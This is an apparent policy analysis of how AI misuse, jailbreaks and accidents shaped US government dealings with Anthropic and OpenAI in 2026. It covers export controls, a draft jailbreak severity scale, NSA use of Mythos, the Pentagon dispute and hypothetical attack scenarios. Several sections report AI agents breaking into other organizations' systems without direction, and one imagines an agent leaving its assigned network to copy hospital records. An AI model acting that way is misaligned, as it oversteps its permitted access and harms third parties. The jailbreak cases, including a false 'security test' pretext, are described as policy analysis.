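Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether they were lawful. Officials can therefore still threaten other developers with the same kind of letter, and a developer that expects to win in court might lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled in its favor.

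### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more of the harmless requests that come up in routine programming, and Fable 5 passes those to a weaker model, so even a successful fix hinders people the government wants to protect. Moussouris argued after the settlement that overly sensitive safeguards hold back defenders while adversaries carry on working.

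Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman) that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity. His department could bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) refers to these terms.

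Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day:

1. **Early access and testing.** When a new model is a real advance in areas that matter to national security, government testers will get it and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
2. **Rapid sharing of misuse findings.** The company will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the fixes, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
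3. **Staff and computing power for joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for its tests. It gave no figures for either.
4. **A common industry standard.** It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and testing that applies to all frontier developers.

Anthropic says the list mixes existing work with new proposals, but doesn't say which items are new. The only earlier work it names is nearly two years of collaboration on testing models before release, so the first commitment is largely a continuation. Government testers had already worked on Anthropic's filters in 2025 and on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The second commitment also has a precedent, since Anthropic told the authorities about the Chinese espionage campaign before it told the public. The promises of dedicated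 teams and computing power look newer. So does the common standard, though Amodei was already calling for industry-wide rules before the order.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was that nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

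Anthropic proposes to score a jailbreak by adding up ratings on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. If it takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

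Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably also score 0, since weaker models produced the same results. The scale thus builds in the argument that Anthropic lost on June 12. This approach is defensible, because officials who want to reduce attacks should care whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new. But people judging an attack that has already happened may care more about the harm. In the hospital case, the false story about a security test could score 0 if any free model would have done the same work, even though criminals would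 still have the patients' records. Assessors could raise the level, but a developer that needed them to do so would struggle to use the score in its defense.

### The request to OpenAI

While the controls were in force, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration was to approve customers case by case and hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies spot threats before hostile governments got access.

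OpenAI had shown officials the model and its launch plans in advance. It described its agreement to the limited preview as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, Fortune (2026) notes. Altman said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". When OpenAI launched the model generally in July, it said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", DW reports.

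OpenAI got much gentler treatment. It knew about the restriction before launch and never had to withdraw a model from paying customers. But OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that developers like this arrangement, given the pressure the Center for American Progress described.

### Allies without access

The order covered every foreign national, so it applied equally to a British bank and a Chinese intelligence officer. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its non-American staff lost access along with everyone else. The June 26 exemption did not fully fix this, since Anthropic initially restored Mythos 5 only to organizations in the United States. When the controls ended, the company was still discussing with officials when its international partners could regain access to the model.

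Foreign governments and companies had been asking for Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers now called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. At the G7 summit on June 17, Amodei asked leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over regulation.

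The reaction did not stop allies from using American models, as OpenAI's later work with Ukraine and NATO shows. But a foreign hospital that relies on one for its defense must plan for losing access to it in an evening over a dispute it has no part in. Foreign customers may worry about this more as a developer gets closer to the US government.

### Blame, partnership or pressure?

The blame view explains much of the order. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The senator at the imagined hearing said the same about the developer in the hospital case. Sacks used Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos against the company. The government then forced a withdrawal, one of the clearest losses of standing, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

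But the blame view can't easily explain why officials restricted GPT-5.6 too, since no one had publicly reported a serious jailbreak of it. An official told Axios that other models then on the market were no threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. This suggests the model's abilities mattered more than the flaw in its safeguards. The flaw and Anthropic's response to it may explain why officials gave Anthropic an ultimatum but made a request to OpenAI.

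The settlement looks more like partnership. Anthropic promised earlier access and more shared intelligence, and it is helping to write the standard officials may use to judge the next jailbreak. These are three of the five signs of partnership. There is no public evidence of the other two, new contracts and newly cleared staff, and the Pentagon's supply-chain finding remained in place. Anthropic also dealt mostly with the Commerce Department and the White House, though officials told Axios that they had scheduled meetings with the CIA.

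Pressure probably brought about some of this. Lutnick tied the end of the controls to Anthropic's commitments and kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Bove points out that investors would dislike the risk of another shutdown. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

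It is harder to say how much of the settlement was new. Anthropic had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind Executive Order 14409, and Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models days before Lutnick used such a power. Without the order, the company would probably have given officials early access to its next model anyway. The pressure seems to have sped up the cooperation and added staff and computing power, and it made some voluntary cooperation a condition of staying on the market. If partnership means that a developer can refuse and still release its model, Anthropic's arrangement now looks closer to a license.

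The government acted in June because it feared misuse, so its response is an uncertain guide to what officials would do after a real attack. If an attack crippled a hospital, they might act even faster. They would also need things from the developer that they didn't need in June, such as the attackers' account details and a fix within hours, and a similar order could make these harder to provide. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In the hospital example, if the engineer who best understood the jailbreak were Canadian, they would lose access to the model that evening. In June, Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait two weeks for an exemption, and it covered only Mythos 5.

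## Can partnership or exclusion come about without an attack?

By early June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market, the company reportedly had engineers working inside the NSA. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had spent three months trying to get rid of Anthropic's products. No attack had prompted either development. So if closer ties or a ban follow within weeks of an attack, the attack didn't necessarily cause them. A new model's abilities, a contract dispute or an accident could also cause them, and there were examples of all three in 2026.

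### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a common video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

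Hospitals run on software like this, so a criminal group with Mythos Preview might not have needed a careless employee or a stolen password to get in. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then adding about 150 organizations, after several weeks of work with the US government and others.

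Anthropic talked to American officials about the model before announcing it publicly. After the announcement, the intelligence agencies began discussing how such tools might help both friendly and hostile forces, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026). On April 17, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Bessent. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone up to Wiles so she could "hear Dario out". Both sides wanted to keep Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon separate from the company's dealings with everyone else.

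The agencies mostly wanted Mythos Preview for defense. The Energy Department worries about the electric grid and the Treasury about banks, and the model could find weaknesses in both. One official explained the Energy Department's position in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026): "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid. So you want Anthropic."

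The espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed five months earlier led to two letters from Congress and a hearing, but to no known contract or White House meeting. Mythos Preview got Amodei into the White House in ten days. This suggests that a model's abilities interest officials more than its misuse does, though the comparison slightly understates their interest in misuse. The hackers in 2025 got into only a handful of organizations, while Mythos Preview had found holes in software that almost everyone uses. An attack that exploited those holes would have got more attention than the 2025 campaign did.

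Officials also worried that hackers with a model like Mythos could break into the financial system, so they were responding partly to an attack they expected. A second official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos, a "cyber weapon", to win friends in the government, but admitted that the tactics were working. If so, a company's warnings about its own product can bring it closer to the government before an attack, even though a senator could quote the same warnings against it afterwards.

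### The NSA's use of Mythos

Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 19. One said the agency was among the organizations in Glasswing that Anthropic had not named, and that use of the model was spreading elsewhere in the Defense Department. Another official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies already used Anthropic's products, so the model may not have been hard to introduce.

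In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the Mythos model and support its use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the report said that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations and that the model could help it break into Chinese or Iranian networks. Small Wars Journal (2026) considers the offensive use unconfirmed. In August, the New York Times, as cited by Defense One, reported more cautiously that the agency was experimenting with Mythos, testing the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in foreign ones. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since finding a weakness is the step before using it.

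The roughly six engineers matter more here than the operations. Newly cleared staff at Anthropic would be one sign of partnership, and these engineers are the closest thing to that on public record, because people who work inside the NSA normally need clearances. Anthropic reached this point because its model was good and the agency wanted help with it.

Senator Warner said in June that the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood an authorized exercise in which the agency's own testers attack internal networks to find weak points. Even on the milder account, the agency learned about the danger from a test rather than from a hostile group's attack.

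The government's June export controls cut off some of its own NSA analysts from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Anthropic had shut down the model to comply with the controls, which the Commerce Secretary imposed in a letter about foreign nationals. The testers also lost access, because their permission to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. The agency may have kept older versions under separate arrangements. A tester halfway through checking a military network would have had to stop or continue with a weaker tool.

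Access that depends on a company's own program is evidently less secure than it looks. That may be one reason Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "all the models". He also said it was having many conversations with frontier companies, though he wouldn't name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. By then OpenAI and other developers had models with similar hacking abilities, so the agency had alternatives to the supplier it had just temporarily lost.

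### Foreign spies and code-breaking

In the autumn of 2026, the NSA turned its interest to encryption, the field it knows best. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages. On December 2, the NSA and American technology companies announced that one or more important encryption protocols were weaker than experts had believed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

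By then, three developers had already stopped some of their research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic had held back its AI-powered work on cryptography since October and Google since November, and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA had also shown the companies proposed rules:

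- People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant discovery in AI-powered code-breaking.
- Developers would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic said on December 5 that they were already doing this.

On December 8, the NSA described its role differently. It said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies to defend against this (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It denied slowing technology down. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) describes the statement as an apparent reply to the reports about cryptography. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with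 AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, points out that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause that work.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lotz cites reporting by VandeHei that the NSA feared China would steal the discoveries and use them to crack encryption. An agency with that fear might well protect the companies from spies and also ask them to stop producing what would be most dangerous if stolen. Trump's June memorandum put protection against theft on the government's agenda anyway.

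If the clearance rule takes effect, it will give frontier developers far more cleared staff than the handful of engineers at the NSA. The rule would be unusual because the government has rarely required clearances for theoretical research, though companies often need them for secret government work. Geo News compares the proposal to the 1990s, when officials tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

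It's less clear that this would be a partnership. Sam Altman supported the government's role and said that "who sees what when" was for officials to decide. Researchers at the companies were frustrated by the pause, according to the sources. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own discoveries if officials classified them, and the Canadian engineer in the hospital example would have the same problem with a jailbreak that officials classified. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be formal requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer could refuse.

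Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That is a good argument against a long pause, but a weaker one against a short pause that gives banks and hospitals time to change their encryption.

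### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over the terms of a contract. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. Pentagon officials considered these limits too vague, and some said the company might not be available when the military needed it, which Anthropic denies.

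On February 27, 2026, after the talks failed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both gave these orders on social media and neither cited a law, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) point out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. The same day, the Pentagon expanded its contract with OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic.

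The legal basis followed on March 4, in two letters that relied on different laws. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that one law covers supply-chain risks in the Defense Department's own purchasing, and the other is part of a broader act on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge the letters in different courts, which disagreed.

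Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation on March 26 while the case continued, but an appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to pause the second. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime and promised to work quickly. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation around the start of June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

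Lin ruled for Anthropic again on August 27 and struck down the first designation because it violated the company's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

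The appeals court upheld the second designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to see Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports limits on using Claude, both by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work. A software company could therefore use Claude for a city hospital project but not a Navy one. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further appeal.

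During the same months, other parts of the government came to rely on the company more:

| 2026 | Pentagon and the courts | NSA and the rest of the government |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | Pentagon designates Anthropic twice, and Lin blocks one designation | Trump's order covers every agency until the courts put it on hold |
| April | Appeals court leaves the other designation in force | Amodei visits the White House, and the NSA reportedly uses Mythos Preview |
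| June | Pentagon has reaffirmed the designation | Anthropic engineers reportedly work at the NSA, and parts of the agency lose Mythos 5 for a time |
| August | Lin strikes down the designation she had blocked | NSA experiments with Mythos |
| Autumn | Appeals court upholds the other designation | Anthropic reportedly pauses cryptography research at the NSA's request |

The NSA could do this because its use of Mythos was exempt from the ban. Anthropic's limits were also less of an obstacle for the agency than for officials who wanted no restrictions at all. The NSA mainly spies on foreigners, so the limit on mass surveillance of Americans mattered less to it, and the limit on autonomous weapons didn't affect testing networks for vulnerabilities. Small Wars Journal expects Congress and allies to ask how a company that considered Mythos too dangerous for the public could place staff at a spy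 agency. Anthropic could answer that it feared criminals having the model, and that the NSA was one of the organizations it wanted to help.

The dispute shows how easily someone could wrongly attribute an exclusion to an attack. The Pentagon complained that Claude refused too much, and the negotiations had begun well before Gambit Security published its first report on the Mexican breaches in late February. But that report came out within days of the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic. An observer who knew only the dates could conclude, in line with the blame view, that the Pentagon excluded the company as a security risk because a criminal had used Claude to rob a government.

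### When models broke in on their own

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems with no attacker directing them. The best-known case involved OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face. Renewed calls for curbs on AI followed, a less friendly response than Congress's to the espionage campaign.

By August 5, the political reaction had reached the White House. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that day that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", and the big technology companies pitched ideas for keeping their federal contracts. The companies may have feared losing those contracts, or they may have seen a chance to sell something.

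It's hard to know how much of this the accidental breaches caused. The day before Tucker's article, officials had presented the unpublished review framework to the largest developers, on a schedule set in June, before anyone had disclosed the breaches. So the White House would have been talking privately to the same companies that week even without the breaches, though they could have made the talks more urgent or added subjects to them.

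OpenAI also did not visibly lose any government business because of the accidents. In August, the month after the breach at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 became available to federal customers through the company's government-approved service, according to Defense One. The agreement with Ukraine followed in September. OpenAI also expanded its offers of help to defenders after the breach, though it had begun making them earlier.

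Accidents and misuse seem to have moved developers in roughly the same direction so far, toward more private contact with officials and more promises of help. But they call for different relationships. Suppose a company had told an AI agent to test the company's own network, and the agent had wandered into the hospital's and copied the patient records. There would be no stolen payment card to trace and no group for the FBI to pursue. The developer would already know who was responsible, so it wouldn't need the NSA to find out. Officials would want to know why the agent left its assigned network, whether it could happen again, and who had been watching it. CAISI or an accident investigator could ask an inspector's questions like these just as well as the NSA could.

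In the first hours, it might be unclear whether the break-in was an accident or deliberate misuse. The hospital would see only an intruder working very fast. The developer would have to check whether a person had told the agent to break in, and the NSA might look for signs of a foreign government. If it was an accident, the developer could start as a partner against a supposed attacker and come under investigation within days. An investigation of the developer could also turn into a partnership if investigators found in the logs that an outsider had instructed the agent.

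The difference between misuse and loss of control may matter less to the public than to officials. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment blamed a careless developer about as much for one as for the other.

### What is left for an attack to explain

Even without an attack, the abilities of a new Anthropic model have led to early access for the government, company engineers working inside the NSA and a proposal for many more clearances. A quarrel has also led to a ban. An attack could still affect when such steps happen, how quickly, how much stays secret and which company the government works with.

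An attack might end a deadlock. Two lawsuits have not ended the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which continued even while the NSA was using the company's best model. If attackers then used Claude to cripple a military hospital, officials who wanted the company back could argue that the ban was keeping out engineers they needed. Officials who wanted it gone could argue that they had been right all along. The attack would determine when officials had to settle the argument, but they would be arguing from positions held since February.

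After an attack, investigators need the developer's logs within hours, while a new model creates no such urgency. Formal ties take longer, whatever prompts them. The hearing on the espionage campaign came five weeks after Anthropic disclosed it, while the White House meeting came ten days after Mythos Preview was announced. Officials would presumably act faster after an attack that closed emergency rooms than after one that stole documents.

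**Secrecy.** The government has kept its review framework secret and may classify discoveries about encryption, even without an attack. An attack would add secrets about who the attackers were and how the NSA knew. It would also involve people who want the facts made public. A hospital whose records were stolen, for example, has to tell its patients, and its lawyers will want to see what the developer knew. A relationship that began after an attack could therefore be less secret than one that began with a new model.

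An attack differs most from the other causes in how it determines which developer becomes a partner. The NSA wanted Anthropic because Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws, and it would have had little interest in a company with a mediocre model. Attackers may choose a model because it is cheap or because its safeguards are easy to fool. If the hospital attackers had used the fifth-best model on the market, its developer would have had the account details that the FBI needed that night, and the NSA would have contacted a company it had never considered. That relationship might last only as long as the investigation, since the agency would still prefer another company's model.

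After an attack, an observer can test whether it changed how officials treat developers by comparing the company whose model the attackers used with its rivals. If officials ask every leading company for the same early access or clearances, the models' abilities are the more likely cause, as they were when the White House restricted GPT-5.6 during the Fable 5 dispute. If officials change how they treat only that company, the attack is a better explanation, unless the company was already in a quarrel, as Anthropic was in February.

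The comparison would not show the effect of an attack that frightened officials into treating the whole industry differently. To detect that, the observer would need to know what the government had already planned. If a review starts on a date set months earlier, the attack had little to do with it. If officials had scheduled the review for the following spring but it starts the week after an attack closes a hospital's emergency room, the attack probably brought it forward.

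## Which features of an attack would decide the outcome?

If an attack on a hospital brings a government review of AI models forward by six months, the review could still help or hurt the developer. That probably depends on who attacked, what harm they did, who discovered the attack, whether the developer had ignored a warning, whether rivals could replace it, and how well it already got on with the government. Comparing the misuse cases of 2025 and 2026 helps to separate some of these:

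| Case | Attacker | Harm | Who revealed the AI's role | Ignored warning alleged? | Blame on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign | Foreign state | Stolen data | The developer | No | Mild |
| Mexican breaches | Unknown | Stolen data | A security company | No | Little |
| Tumbler Ridge | Local | Deaths | A newspaper | Yes | Heavy |
| Florida State University | Local | Deaths | Released records | None known | Heavy |

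Both cases with heavy blame involved deaths and a local attacker, so they can't show which factor mattered more. Disclosing an attack itself seems to help a developer less than it might hope, since Anthropic got little blame for the Mexican breaches even though another company revealed them. With only four cases, any of these patterns could be due to chance.

### The attacker and the harm

If the attacker is foreign, the NSA and the Pentagon have a reason to get involved, because foreign threats are their job, and Congress has someone other than the developer to blame. After a domestic attack, the developer mostly deals with police and prosecutors, who want evidence from it and have no classified information to share in return.

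Deaths also work against the developer, because families can sue and speak at hearings, and most state attorneys general are elected officials who gain by acting for them. An agency that has lost files, by contrast, would often prefer not to discuss the loss, as Mexican officials showed.

No known attack that misused AI has both involved a foreign state and killed many people. The closest precedent is September 11, after which officials drove Argenbright out of airport security even though the hijackers were foreign. That suggests many deaths hurt a company more than a foreign culprit helps it, at least when the company has a bad record and can be replaced, but this is one old case from another industry.

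### What the developer knew

A developer that finds an attack itself can give the first public account of it, though in the older cases this helped companies' reputations more than their contracts.

An ignored warning is worse for a developer than a missed attack, because it suggests a choice rather than a failure. Bond reports that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, of rejecting recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Survivors call the alleged rejection a "conscious decision", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Such an accusation can damage a developer's standing even without an attack. In June, for example, officials complained that Anthropic had ignored their concerns about Fable 5.

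This gives developers a reason to monitor their users less. A developer that barely monitors its users gets few warnings, so it could look better in court than one that flagged the killer but misjudged the danger. Courts and officials could avoid this by also asking what a careful developer would have noticed.

### Whether blame costs the developer its contracts

Whether an angry government also stops buying from a company probably depends on how easily it can replace the company and on their existing relationship. Argenbright and BioPort are the best evidence on replaceability, and the demand for Mythos adds to it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agencies were clamoring for new AI tools such as Mythos in June 2026, although the White House had tried to ban Anthropic's products.

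But a developer may not stay irreplaceable for long. The security experts who defended Anthropic that month wrote that its Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that cheaper models can now complete tasks that such models failed six months earlier. Because they cost less, a user can run them many more times on the same problem. So an agency that needs a particular model in June may have several alternatives by December, though the developer would still be the only source of the attackers' account records.

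If a developer has good relations with the government, officials know whom to call, and they would have to defend their earlier choice of supplier if they dropped it. OpenAI's gentler treatment in June is only weak evidence that good relations help, since its model had no publicly known serious jailbreak.

### Espionage through a hosted model

Suppose a foreign intelligence service opens accounts with an American AI developer and uses the developer's model to steal designs from six defense suppliers. The developer notices on the fifth day. It closes the accounts, calls the FBI and the suppliers, and publishes a report three weeks later. The attack injures no one, and the developer had received no warning of it.

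The security agencies would probably take the developer's logs, tell a few of its cleared employees who was responsible, and ask it to report sooner next time. Google's agreement with the NSA and Anthropic's contact with the authorities in 2025 both support this prediction. The agencies also need the help more than they did then. By November 2026, CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used AI hacking tools against federal agencies, states and critical infrastructure (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Microsoft, Google and Amazon had each published findings on who was using the tools.

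A new contract is less likely, since none is known to have followed the 2025 campaign. The prediction would be wrong if agencies dropped the developer over the attack within six months, or if the attack led them to give it a contract they didn't offer its rivals. The prediction could also fail if the hackers had jailbroken the developer's newest model. The Commerce Department might then force the model off the market, as it did in June, and the developer would be fighting one part of the government while helping another.

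Congress would probably write a polite letter and hold a hearing with some sharp questions about the five days. This prediction rests on a single hearing, in December 2025, when such an attack was new. A developer reporting its third such attack might get less credit. The prediction would be wrong if a committee had to subpoena the developer or if either chamber passed a bill to punish it.

Courts would probably have little effect on the outcome, though this prediction rests on reasoning alone. To win damages, a supplier would have to prove in public what it lost and that better safeguards would have prevented the loss, and few defense companies would want to do either. If a supplier sued anyway and a judge let the claim proceed, that would count against this prediction.

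### A killing by a flagged user

Suppose a man in Ohio uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a shopping mall and kills nine people. Two months earlier, the developer's system had flagged his account. A reviewer recommended calling the police, but a manager decided against it and left the account open.

The FBI and local police would demand the records, while the NSA and the Pentagon would mostly stay out of it. Existing defense contracts would continue, as OpenAI's did after Tumbler Ridge. Any new relationship would probably be with the police, perhaps through a direct line for reporting threats. This prediction would be wrong if the Pentagon suspended a contract and cited the killing.

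State officials would act first. Judging by Florida and British Columbia, an attorney general would open an investigation or sue within months. In Congress, some Republicans would join Democrats in wanting the company to pay. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" at a September 2026 hearing on the break-in by OpenAI's own agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The most likely new law is a duty to report threats to the police, because everyone can understand the failure it addresses. If a year passed without a state lawsuit, a state investigation or a serious bill of this kind, this prediction would have been too pessimistic for the developer.

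The families would sue, and the hard legal question would be whether the company owed a duty to strangers. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A developer isn't a therapist, and the man in Ohio may have named a mall but no victim. But the company could hardly call the danger unforeseeable when its own reviewer had foreseen it. A judge would probably let some claims proceed, and the company would then settle. This prediction is based on older law, because no ruling on such a claim is available. An appeals court decision that developers have no duty to warn would refute it.

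The developer may worry more about a court order than about money, because an order would give a judge a say in how the company runs its product. British Columbia also wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays The Guardian's account.

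### Sabotage with an open-weight model

Suppose hackers download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on rented servers. They get into the control systems of a regional power grid and cut off 400,000 homes for three days in January. Several people die.

The technology for this is close, if not quite ready. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, so they must have been closed models. If attempts were independent, three tries with the best open-weight model would produce at least one working plan about 74% of the time, but the attackers would still have to recognize it and carry it out.

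Real attacks have done less damage so far. In August 2026, The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut for four days, with no effect on the wider national supply. Around the same time, hackers used an AI-written script against a device common in American water systems, and some towns told people to boil their water, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026).

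After the blackout, the FBI would call the model's developer and learn very little, because the developer has no logs and may not even know who downloaded the model. It also has no accounts to close, and if it released a safer version, the attackers would keep using the old one. Similarly, copies of Artex, a Chinese-made AI hacking tool that relies on outside models, still circulate even though its developer took the public code down in October (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The model developer's engineers could explain how the model works, but so could any good laboratory that downloaded it.

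Officials would therefore lose little by punishing the developer, especially if it is Chinese. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them (Associated Press, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026). Distrust of China could explain that order even without an attack. An American developer of open-weight models would more likely face new rules. In August, officials told companies that they might extend the government's model review to open-weight models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

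Closed rivals could gain by selling or donating tools for defending the grid, and by telling officials how dangerous the open model is. They already give officials such warnings. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cites an American frontier developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer may well be right about the model's abilities, but it had a commercial interest in the finding.

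This gain has limits. The committees also want an American alternative to the cheap Chinese models, which could help American companies that release open weights. Defenders use open models too. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used one from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to help contain the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Officials might also ask closed developers why they let Chinese companies copy their models' abilities through distillation.

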